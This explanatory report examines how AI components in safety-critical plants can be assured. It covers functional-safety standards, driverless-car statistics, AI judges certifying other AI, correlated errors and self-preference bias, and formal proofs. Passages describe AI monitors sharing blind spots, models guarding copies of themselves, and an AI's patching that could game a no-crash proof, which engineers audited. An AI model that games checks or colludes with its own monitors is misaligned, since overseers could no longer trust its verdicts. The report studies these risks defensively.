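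NCC Group finds most of these supports missing for a learned model. Developers usually describe the task in broad terms, such as finding people in an image, and the training data serve as the specification. If someone could state the right output for every input, ordinary code could probably perform the task. No particular part of the model corresponds to a particular requirement, so a reviewer can't trace one to the other. Passing tests at the boundaries is weak evidence that the model handles the inputs between them, because AI models have failed on inputs far from any boundary. Many models also output a confidence score, but NCC Group advises operators not to rely on it, since little evidence links the score to the chance of being right.

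It concludes that developers cannot currently make an AI component as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. It does not rule out AI in nuclear plants, however, because UK law requires their operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI component that removes more risk than it adds may meet that requirement, provided the remaining risk is tolerable.

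### How IEC 61508 treats AI

An AI component that replaced the reactor's trip would perform a safety function, so the software rules in Part 3 of IEC 61508 would apply to it. A table of design techniques in the 2010 edition marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers can still use the technique, but they have to justify it.

Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think the entry concerns AI that repairs or rearranges a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. They see a neural network that does the controlling itself as part of the design. They argue that such a network can still count as predictable if its error rate is known and low enough, and they would count its errors towards the random hardware failures allowed at each SIL. A SIL 1 function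 may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. If engineers allot half of that rate to the AI, its wrong decisions may cause at most one dangerous failure in 200,000 hours.

Establishing the AI's share by counting failure-free hours alone would take 600,000 hours. Braband and Schäbe prefer that the assessor analyse the model. Their example is a machine that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured quantity. If that quantity follows a bell curve in each group, a short formula gives the error rate for any dividing line. They call the example academic because it assumes that the engineers know the true curves, which nobody does for a large network that reads camera images. A high test score does not make up for this missing knowledge. They illustrate this with four small data sets that have nearly the same summary statistics, although a straight line properly describes only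 one of them.

Peter Bernard Ladkin, a system safety specialist at Causalis in Bielefeld, is more sceptical. His *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) states that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot deal with software whose inner workings cannot be analysed, and that engineers dispute whether statistics can replace them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but Part 7 states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

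Ladkin also criticises ISO/IEC's TR 5469, which describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm often resembles ordinary software, so the report would apply existing safety principles to it. Ladkin compares this description with an experimental NASA fighter aircraft, in which a neural network adjusted the flight commands and could keep learning in the air. The controller sent no queries to the model, and its output was a command to move a control surface rather than a prediction. TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example, so a generous reading might cover the aircraft. But the objection matters for process plants, because an AI controller on a reactor also issues commands and receives their effects as new inputs.

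Ladkin went further in a message to a system safety mailing list on 17 July 2025, which Ellims (2025) quotes in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He wrote that none of the people he knew who were working on the standard's third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet Part 3. Many of them were instead writing a new document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to enclose such networks within critical systems. This is one expert's account of his colleagues' views, and no committee has voted on it, but those colleagues are the people best placed to find a way to meet Part 3.

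### The case for assuring AI directly

Supporters of direct assurance can reply that conventional software never passed the billion-hour test either. People accepted it for other reasons, and they can develop reasons suited to machine learning. The University of York's method for this, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages. Developers first work out from the system's hazards what the component must do. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as how often an object detector may miss a pedestrian at 50 metres. They then justify their choice of data and how they trained the model, test it on data held back from training, and check it again inside the finished system. Each stage adds an argument and its evidence to the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use.

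This restores some of the missing traceability. A reviewer can trace the hazard of hitting a cyclist at night to the number of night-time cyclists in the data, and can object if there are too few. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places such arguments within a wider safety case for the whole system. But a good argument that the data are adequate doesn't establish an error rate. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent test images, the developers can claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for conditions like those in the images. That may be enough for a component backed by a strong safeguard, but it falls far short of showing one error in a billion hours.

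Conservative Bayesian inference combines engineers' reasons for trusting a system with its test results, so that each strengthens the other. Bloomfield and Rushby start with engineers who are 95% sure, from the way they built a system, that it contains no dangerous faults. After n hours without a failure, the engineers can expect about 10n more failure-free hours, ten times what the test hours alone would support. They also don't need confidence in a billion hours on the first day. With only a few copies in service, the first year may total 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing will support. The first year's experience then supports the second, when more copies are in service.

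This result depends on being 95% sure that the system has no faults. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 has faults, so its developers cannot claim that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI components may therefore be ineligible for the method. A small controller for a well-understood process is a better candidate, but its makers would still have to justify the 95%. Under a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should give the next project a (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of success. Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, and somebody has to know that all 18 products really met the target. Even then, a factor of ten is small compared with the gap between a few years of operation and 300,000 years.

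For a small enough network, a computer can prove mathematically, without counting tests, that no input in a stated range leads to a forbidden output. Researchers have done this since 2017 for networks of a few hundred neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The reactor's engineers might prove that the network always commands zero feed when the pressure reading is above 9 bar. Assurance for that one property could then be as good as for conventional software.

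But a proof applies to a description of the system, and Littlewood and Strigini see no formal way to guarantee that the description matches the world. If a blocked sensor reads 6 bar while the vessel is at 12, the theorem about the network still holds, but the vessel may burst. If an engineer can state a property exactly enough to prove it, a line or two of ordinary code could also enforce it on the network's output. Nobody can write a formula that defines a pedestrian, so no proof can show that a network detects pedestrians correctly.

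### The record of driverless cars

The best statistical evidence for an AI system in a dangerous job comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, the largest US operator, has published data on more than 270 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, the company reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. That is 55 fewer serious or fatal crashes, about 3 instead of about 58.

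At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. With three serious crashes instead of none, the 3 in the 3/T rule becomes about 7.8, so the record supports a rate of at most one serious crash in about 1.4 million hours. Of the kinds of evidence for complex AI systems, this comes closest to the levels used in functional safety.

Others have checked parts of it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier study of insurance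 claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern assistance systems.

The surroundings also mattered for these results. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception in the Insurance Institute's study, with a higher crash rate for the driverless cars than for people. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Strictly, the count should restart with each release, but the combined record is fair evidence that Waymo's process for approving releases has worked so far.

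Deaths are rarer, so there is less evidence about them. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Showing that a driverless fleet does no worse takes roughly 300 million miles without a death, and showing that it does ten times better takes 3 billion. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will expect it to be 100 or even 1,000 times better, which would take at least 30 billion. A fleet's record is also weaker evidence of its future safety when the fleet is growing quickly. Waymo had driven about 171 million miles by the end of 2025 and added another 100 million in the next six months. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a kind of accident that had never happened in the first 171 million miles had a more than one in three chance of happening in the next 100 million.

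Waymo could gather this evidence because many cars share the same software and most of their crashes are minor. A chemical company may own only one reactor of a given design, and it cannot estimate how often reactors burst from a record of minor bursts. A driverless taxi also replaces a human driver who crashes more often, so a moderate error rate can still save lives. In the reactor, the alternative to an AI component alone is an AI component with a trip, and omitting the trip would save only the price of a pressure switch, a relay and a valve.

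## Whether one AI system can certify another

Nobody can run the reactor's AI component for 300 years to see whether it is safe, and no engineer can work out its behaviour by reading its trained parameters. Another AI system might do better by going through the component's training data and test results and simulating a million upsets overnight. It could then report that the component is safe enough to run without a trip, but the owners would still have to decide how much to trust that report.

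### The circularity argument

The main argument that AI cannot certify AI has four premises:

1. A verdict justifies no more confidence than people have reason to place in whoever gives it.
2. Nobody knows in advance how reliable an AI assessor is, so somebody has to show it.
3. If the evidence for its reliability is another AI system's verdict, the same question arises about that system.
4. A chain made only of such verdicts either never ends or returns to a system that is already in it.

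So the chain has to end in another kind of evidence, such as a record of what happened to systems the assessor passed, a physical test, or a set of examples whose right answers people established themselves.

This conclusion allows AI anywhere in the chain except at the end, so it is narrower than the slogan "AI cannot certify AI". It also applies only to verdicts that people take on trust. If the assessor supplies a mathematical proof that a small conventional program can check, people can rely on the check instead. The premises are just as plausible with "human inspector" in place of "AI system", so they are not specific to AI.

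People often confuse circularity with two other arguments. One is that similar models share blind spots, so an AI assessor may miss another AI system's faults. The other is that an AI assessor may favour outputs that resemble its own. Both are claims about how models behave, which experiments can test. The circularity objection is about whether people know how reliable the assessor is, so it would apply even to one that never made a mistake, until somebody had shown how good it was. An assessor with serious blind spots could still be useful to someone who had measured them on known cases and knew how far to discount its verdicts.

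### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers submit 1,000 AI controllers for assessment and 100 are unsafe. The AI assessor wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones, so it passes 810 of the 900. If it misses 5% of the unsafe ones, it passes 5 of them. The chance that a controller it passes is unsafe is then 5 in 815, or about 0.6%. If the assessor misses half of the unsafe ones, the chance is 50 in 860, or about 5.8%.

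The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds that a passed system is unsafe = odds before the assessment × (share of unsafe systems passed / share of safe systems passed)

Before the assessment, the odds that the system is unsafe are 1 to 9. The better assessor passes 5% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so a pass from it multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.9, an 18-fold reduction. A pass from the worse assessor reduces them by less than half. An assessor that passed 90% of both safe and unsafe systems would leave the odds unchanged.

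The owners cannot tell from the assessor's report which case holds. An assessor that cannot detect a fault will not list it among the faults it might have missed, so its report on a dangerous controller may look just like its report on a safe one. The owners cannot tell from the overall pass rate either, because nobody knows what share of the controllers is unsafe. The better assessor passes 81.5% of the controllers and the worse one passes 86%, but the better one would also pass 86% if only 4.7% of the controllers were unsafe.

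An AI assessor that caught 95% of faults in a trial could still miss half of them in use. If developers had already fixed every fault that a similar model found in their controllers, the remaining faults would mostly be ones that this kind of model fails to detect.

Adding a second AI assessor, and accepting only controllers that pass both, helps if the two miss different systems:

| Assessors | Unsafe systems passed | Safe systems passed | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
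|---|---|---|---|
| One, missing 5% | 5 | 810 | 0.6% |
| One, missing 50% | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Two, each missing 5% independently | 0.25 | 729 | 0.03% |
| Two, missing the same 5% | 5 | 729 | 0.7% |

In the last row, the second assessor makes the result slightly worse, because it rejects another 81 safe controllers but no additional unsafe ones. The reactor's trip would cut bursts by about the same factor in every row, because high pressure opens the switch regardless of what the assessors missed.

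### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which developers already widely use to grade other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

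Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the agreement, since accurate models would then agree on an answer that was actually right, but they can hardly explain all of it.

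Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. With 60% agreement, a judge would approve another model's wrong answers on about 60 of every 100 questions that both got wrong. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were different.

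*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) finds the same pattern. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

A panel of judges can therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They did this for 1,000 pairs, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The number of effective votes comes from a formula that statisticians use for surveys:

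effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The measured φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. A simulation of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. This is probably the most worrying figure for someone who relies on an AI panel to approve a dangerous machine, because a unanimous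 pass would reassure them most.

Part of this could reflect the task, since people also disagree about many of the sentence pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli tried to fix this by asking the models to reason step by step, but that made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. Using only the best judge from each company reduced it to 1.93. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, so buying the assessor from a different supplier is weak protection.

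Safety researchers at the University of York have warned about models that guard copies of themselves. This is the extreme case in Kohli's formula, where φ is 1 and any number of judges counts as one vote. Copies can still give different answers if their instructions differ or their output is partly random, but they all lack whatever the model failed to learn in training.

These experiments used questions with short, definite answers, unlike the assessment of a reactor controller, and Kohli's panel consisted of models that companies have since replaced. A language model and a small controller trained on valve settings also have little in common, so there is no reason to expect them to make the same errors. Shared errors are more likely between the assessor and the project's other AI tools, such as those that wrote the simulator, chose the test cases or drafted the hazard study. If an AI tool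 leaves a blocked cooling pipe out of the hazard study, a similar model may not detect the omission.

### Whether AI judges favour their own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. A judge can also rate its own answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias as the difference between the judge's score for its own answer and a reference score that stands in for the answer's real quality. This measure can still mislead, because a judge may endorse its own wrong answer on a question that is too hard for it, when it would have endorsed another model's wrong answer just as readily.

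The bias varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings that large models gave their own answers with the ratings other judges gave the same answers. On one set of questions the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did.

Choosing a more capable judge does not reliably reduce self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this bias in 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

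The research group Epoch AI gave six of the newest models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six met the standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An earlier round in October had only 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and Epoch itself sets the standard for good work. The finding therefore shows a tendency in current models but gives no error rate that an engineer could use in a calculation.

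Self-preference probably matters little when an AI assesses a controller that outputs valve settings, because valve settings don't resemble the assessor's own writing. It matters more when the product is itself a language model. It could also matter when an AI tool has written the assurance case, because an assessor from the same model family might find the document more convincing than it should. RAND, a US research institute, finds that existing AI judges are biased and disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

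### What human assessors add

Human assessors are fallible too, so their reliability also needs to be shown, and in established fields it has been. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that a system meets its safety requirements. The methods are mostly code review, automated analysis of the program text, and testing. A regulator who trusts these methods relies on the record of real aircraft rather than on another assessor's judgment.

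But the same record shows people failing at requirements validation, a different step that relies on engineers' skill to decide whether the safety requirements cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to this step. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow.

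Human assessors earned their good record by checking conventional software, which they could do because they understood how it works. That record doesn't cover an engineer who signs off the reactor's neural network after reading some test reports. For this task, human assessors may have no better evidence of their reliability than an AI assessor has. If so, ending the chain of checks with a person is no better than ending it with an AI system.

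Accountability gives human assessors a reason to look harder and to refuse when unsure, because they can lose a licence or end up in court over a certificate they sign. After an accident, investigators can also question them about what they examined. Accountability doesn't guarantee that the original judgment was correct, and an assessor paid by the manufacturer also has a reason to be lenient. An AI system can't lose a licence, but the company that supplies it can be liable for its verdicts, and so can the engineer who relies on them. Requiring a responsible person to sign therefore makes sense, but that person still needs evidence that the AI assessor works.

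Human errors are also correlated. The two operators who checked the same fuel tank, for example, probably influenced each other. Using the same sentence pairs, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats people as interchangeable, drawing ten answers at random from the 100 for each pair. It therefore leaves out habits that particular people share, for example from having had the same teacher, and may overstate their independence.

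Human mistakes also spread differently from AI mistakes. Suppose 100 plants buy the same faulty controller and each hires its own inspector. Unless the inspectors all think alike, some will almost certainly notice the fault and can warn the others, even if each has only a 50% chance of noticing it. If all the plants use the same AI assessor, it may miss the fault at every one.

### The case for an AI assessor

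Supporters of using AI to check AI can accept all four premises and still reply that the chain can be short. People can test the AI assessor on systems whose safety is known from other evidence, such as accident records, physical trials or faults that engineers planted. On this view, the tests measure how reliable the assessor's verdicts are, and the reasoning isn't circular because the evidence is independent of the assessor.

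An AI assessor's miss rate is in one respect easier to measure than a human inspector's, because the AI can judge thousands of known cases in a day and the same version can then judge the real ones. Few human inspectors have their miss rate measured. An AI assessor can also examine far more scenarios than a human team. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems consisting mostly of AI need external checking to operate dependably, and that this checking will probably involve more AI.

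An imperfect AI assessor can still be useful. One that stops only half of the unsafe controllers makes nobody worse off, as long as the owners keep their other safeguards. Kohli's results also partly support using panels. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0% was an improvement for anyone who did not know which judge was best. Finding the best judge requires cases with known answers. The panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs when it was unanimous but on only 63.1% of the others, so engineers could send the disputed cases to people.

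The difficulty is getting enough known cases. By the 3/T rule, applied to cases instead of hours, an assessor that catches 60 unsafe systems out of 60 has a miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate of at most 0.5% with the same confidence requires catching 600 out of 600. Hardly any company has 60 reactor controllers it knows to be unsafe, let alone 600. Engineers can make some by planting faults, but they will plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

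Kohli cites a theorem by Florian Dorner and colleagues (2025) showing that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of cases with independently known answers that an evaluation needs. This limit holds even with the best statistical correction for the judge's bias. An evaluation that would otherwise take 3,000 such cases would still need at least 1,500.

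Researchers test AI judges on sets of examples with supposedly correct answers. If AI models supplied those answers, the test can also become circular without anyone noticing. RewardBench 2, for example, takes some of its answers from other language models, including cases where GPT-4o and Claude agreed. Kohli used an older version of the benchmark to avoid testing AI judges against answers from their own model families. Anyone who reads that an AI assessor is "95% accurate" therefore needs to know who or what decided the right answers.

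A measured miss rate holds only for cases like those in the test. An assessor's good results on distillation columns are little evidence of how well it will assess reactors, where a mistake can set off a runaway reaction. A new version of the assessor needs a new test, for the same reason a retrained controller does.

The rate can also become wrong because developers respond to the verdicts. Suppose a developer keeps submitting slightly different versions of an unsafe design until one passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Developers can also do this to human inspectors, but an inspector who receives a fourteenth version will probably become suspicious, and each inspection costs money. An AI assessor might process all 14 in an afternoon. The owners would have to limit resubmissions or keep a separate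 set of tests that the developers never see.

Bloomfield and Rushby set two conditions for AI checkers. A checker must differ from the system it monitors, which addresses shared blind spots, and it must be demonstrably more reliable, which addresses circularity as long as the evidence of reliability comes from outside AI. Meeting both conditions with general-purpose language models will be hard, because the more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data also had the errors that agreed most. A checker with a narrower task is more likely to meet them. Predicting whether the reactor's pressure will pass 9 bar in the next minute is easier than running the whole plant for profit, and every minute of operation shows whether the prediction was right.

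Even a well-tested assessor's verdict applies only to a particular system in particular surroundings. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it never certifies software separately from its function in a specific aircraft. An AI assessor that has examined only the reactor's neural network cannot determine whether the relief valve is big enough or whether the trip shares a sensor with the controller. The plant could be unsafe even if the assessor is right that the network is accurate.

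### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, can look like a proof that AI cannot certify AI. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose a procedure could determine, for any program, whether it ever sends a dangerous command. For any program P that sends no commands, one can write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends a dangerous command. The new program sends that command if and only if P finishes, so the procedure could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

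The theorem limits every general procedure, whether it is a trained network, a hand-written analysis tool or a checklist that an engineer follows, so it is no reason to trust an AI assessor less than any other kind.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, and an assessor only has to judge one system at a time. Engineers can also let a checker return "don't know" and treat that as a rejection. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, but it can be designed never to pass an unsafe one.

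The proof also does not apply to a network that calculates a valve setting from the current readings, because the network performs a fixed number of steps and then stops. If it has two sensors that can each give 4,096 different readings, there are about 17 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. With 100 such sensors, the number of inputs has 362 digits, which is too many to try in practice, but the obstacle is the amount of work, which depends on the design. The reactor's trip has one input and one limit, so a technician can use a hand pump and a pressure gauge to check the pressure at which it acts.

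## What AI can do in verification when something else checks the result

The circularity argument applies only to verdicts that people take on trust. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and for those it hardly matters who or what found them. If an AI system reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, describes such evidence as a certificate, a mathematical term for something that takes far less effort to check than to find. (It has nothing to do with the certificates that safety regulators issue.)

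A fault reported by an AI can also be checked. Suppose an AI tool searches a simulation of the reactor for ways to burst the vessel, and reports a sequence of valve settings that defeats the trip. An engineer can rerun the sequence and see whether the pressure passes the vessel's limit. The tool could be wrong nine times in ten and still be worth using, since a false alarm only means an unnecessary rerun. But if the tool reports no such sequence, there is nothing to rerun, and the owners again need to know how reliable the tool is.

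There is a large-scale example in software security. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the company's model Mythos Preview reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6% of those. That rate is a good reason to follow up the model's reports, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

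Checking is also harder when a fault leaves no obvious trace. Conventional tools can detect a crash, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely detect logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. A programmable trip that closes the feed at 12 bar instead of 10 has a logic bug, and no tool can recognise it unless somebody has written down the 10 bar limit.

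### A proof that a small program can check

A proof can show that a whole class of faults is absent, which a list of discovered faults cannot do. Suppose the reactor's trip ran on a small industrial computer. People would first agree on a specification and write it in a formal language. It would require that, for every possible sequence of readings, if the pressure reading is above 10 bar, the program switches off the output that holds the feed valve open before it takes the next reading.

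An AI system then writes a proof that the program does this. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The part of the checker that tests the steps is called the kernel. In Lean and Rocq, two widely used proof checkers, the kernel is conventional software and is tiny compared with the largest proofs it checks.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs that code is correct one of the best uses of language models. If a model invents a plausible but invalid step, the proof checker's kernel will reject it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would choose AI-written code over handwritten code if the AI can supply such a proof.

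The proof can be much longer than anyone could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes running out of memory during the check and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

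### The proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this method to code that many other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project worked and criticises what it proved.

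Writing a new specification for each library would have been slow, so the engineers reused existing tests called fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that pass random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. They compiled each library with its harness in a mode that turns invalid memory accesses into crashes. They then generated the specification automatically from the compiled program and formal models of the processor and operating system. The specification essentially required that the test program never crash, whatever bytes it received. Claude wrote the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

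When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead. Patching made it easy to cheat, because a program that does nothing never crashes, so the engineers penalised patches and logged and audited all of them. The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would probably miss because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

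The proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. About a week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind for an entire x86 program on Linux.

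The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. Lim and colleagues report that it took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The library project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The saving is large, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The library proofs mainly rule out crashes, and a trip program that never closed the feed could pass a no-crash proof. Many of the library's harnesses also test something more, such as whether a compressed file decompresses to the original.

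Lim and colleagues also object that a harness covers only one way of using a library. They illustrate this with a small library that lets a program read data in chunks. Its harness reads only once, which is safe, so the proof succeeds and is correct. But an ordinary user could still trigger a bug by reading 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, because the second read would include 16 bytes from beyond the end.

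Lim and colleagues compared the harnesses for 29 of the libraries with the full list of functions that other programs can call, and found that the harnesses used 22.1% of these functions on average. They then had AI agents write broader harnesses, which try the permitted calls in any legal order and use 89.3% of the functions, and reviewed these by hand. They left out two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness that large. They published the broader harnesses as challenges for others, because proofs about them will be harder to write.

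### A learned certificate for a controller

A proof about a program is not enough for the reactor's AI controller, because its safety also depends on how the plant responds. Control engineers often prove that a plant is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a formula V that assigns a number to every state of the plant. If the state x changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x) and the target state is x = 0, V has to meet these conditions in a region around the target:

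V(0) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

The last condition means that V falls whenever the plant is away from the target. A plant that starts close enough to the target must then settle there, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

For example, let x be the reactor's deviation from its target temperature, in tens of degrees, and suppose that dx/dt = −x + x³ with the AI controller running. The first term represents the cooling, and the second represents a reaction that speeds up as the reactor gets hotter. If V = x², its rate of change is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²). This is negative for any nonzero deviation of less than 10 degrees, so the deviation shrinks toward zero. Above 10 degrees, the heating exceeds the cooling and the temperature runs away.

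Such functions are often very hard to find for real plants. The University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* describes how the mathematician Jun Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to learn one. A separate program then used rigorous computation and logic to verify that the network met the conditions. Checking the conditions at a million sample points would not be enough, because they could fail between those points. One solution is to divide the region into small boxes and calculate a bound that holds everywhere in each box. The team's method matched or outperformed traditional approaches on several difficult control problems. Liu describes the checking program as another form of AI, but it works by logic, so the verification doesn't rely on one neural network to judge another.

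### What people still have to trust

An accepted proof still depends on the specification, the checker and the model of the physical world. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to get a wrong result from the checker.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a specification goes wrong. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right and also allows zero. That makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since no proof of a false statement will pass, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

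*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of this from a test of AI tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The testers supplied the false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The trip's specification would have the same defect if it assumed that the pressure reading always stays between 0 and 8 bar. A program that never closed the feed would then meet the requirement to close it above 10 bar.

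AI-written specifications often have such problems. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Of these, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. People therefore have to read the specification themselves, which is easy for the trip's one requirement and much harder for a large library.

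A proof can also be about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the data store Etcd, it produced essentially the specification from a published paper on the algorithm that Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. The library project avoided this problem by working from the compiled program.

Kernels can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's kernel accepted a false proof that somebody had produced with AI help in July 2026. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean comes with four additional kernels. Users can check a proof with all of them, which protects against a bug in one kernel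 as long as the others do not share it. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of the additional kernels and proved it consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof.

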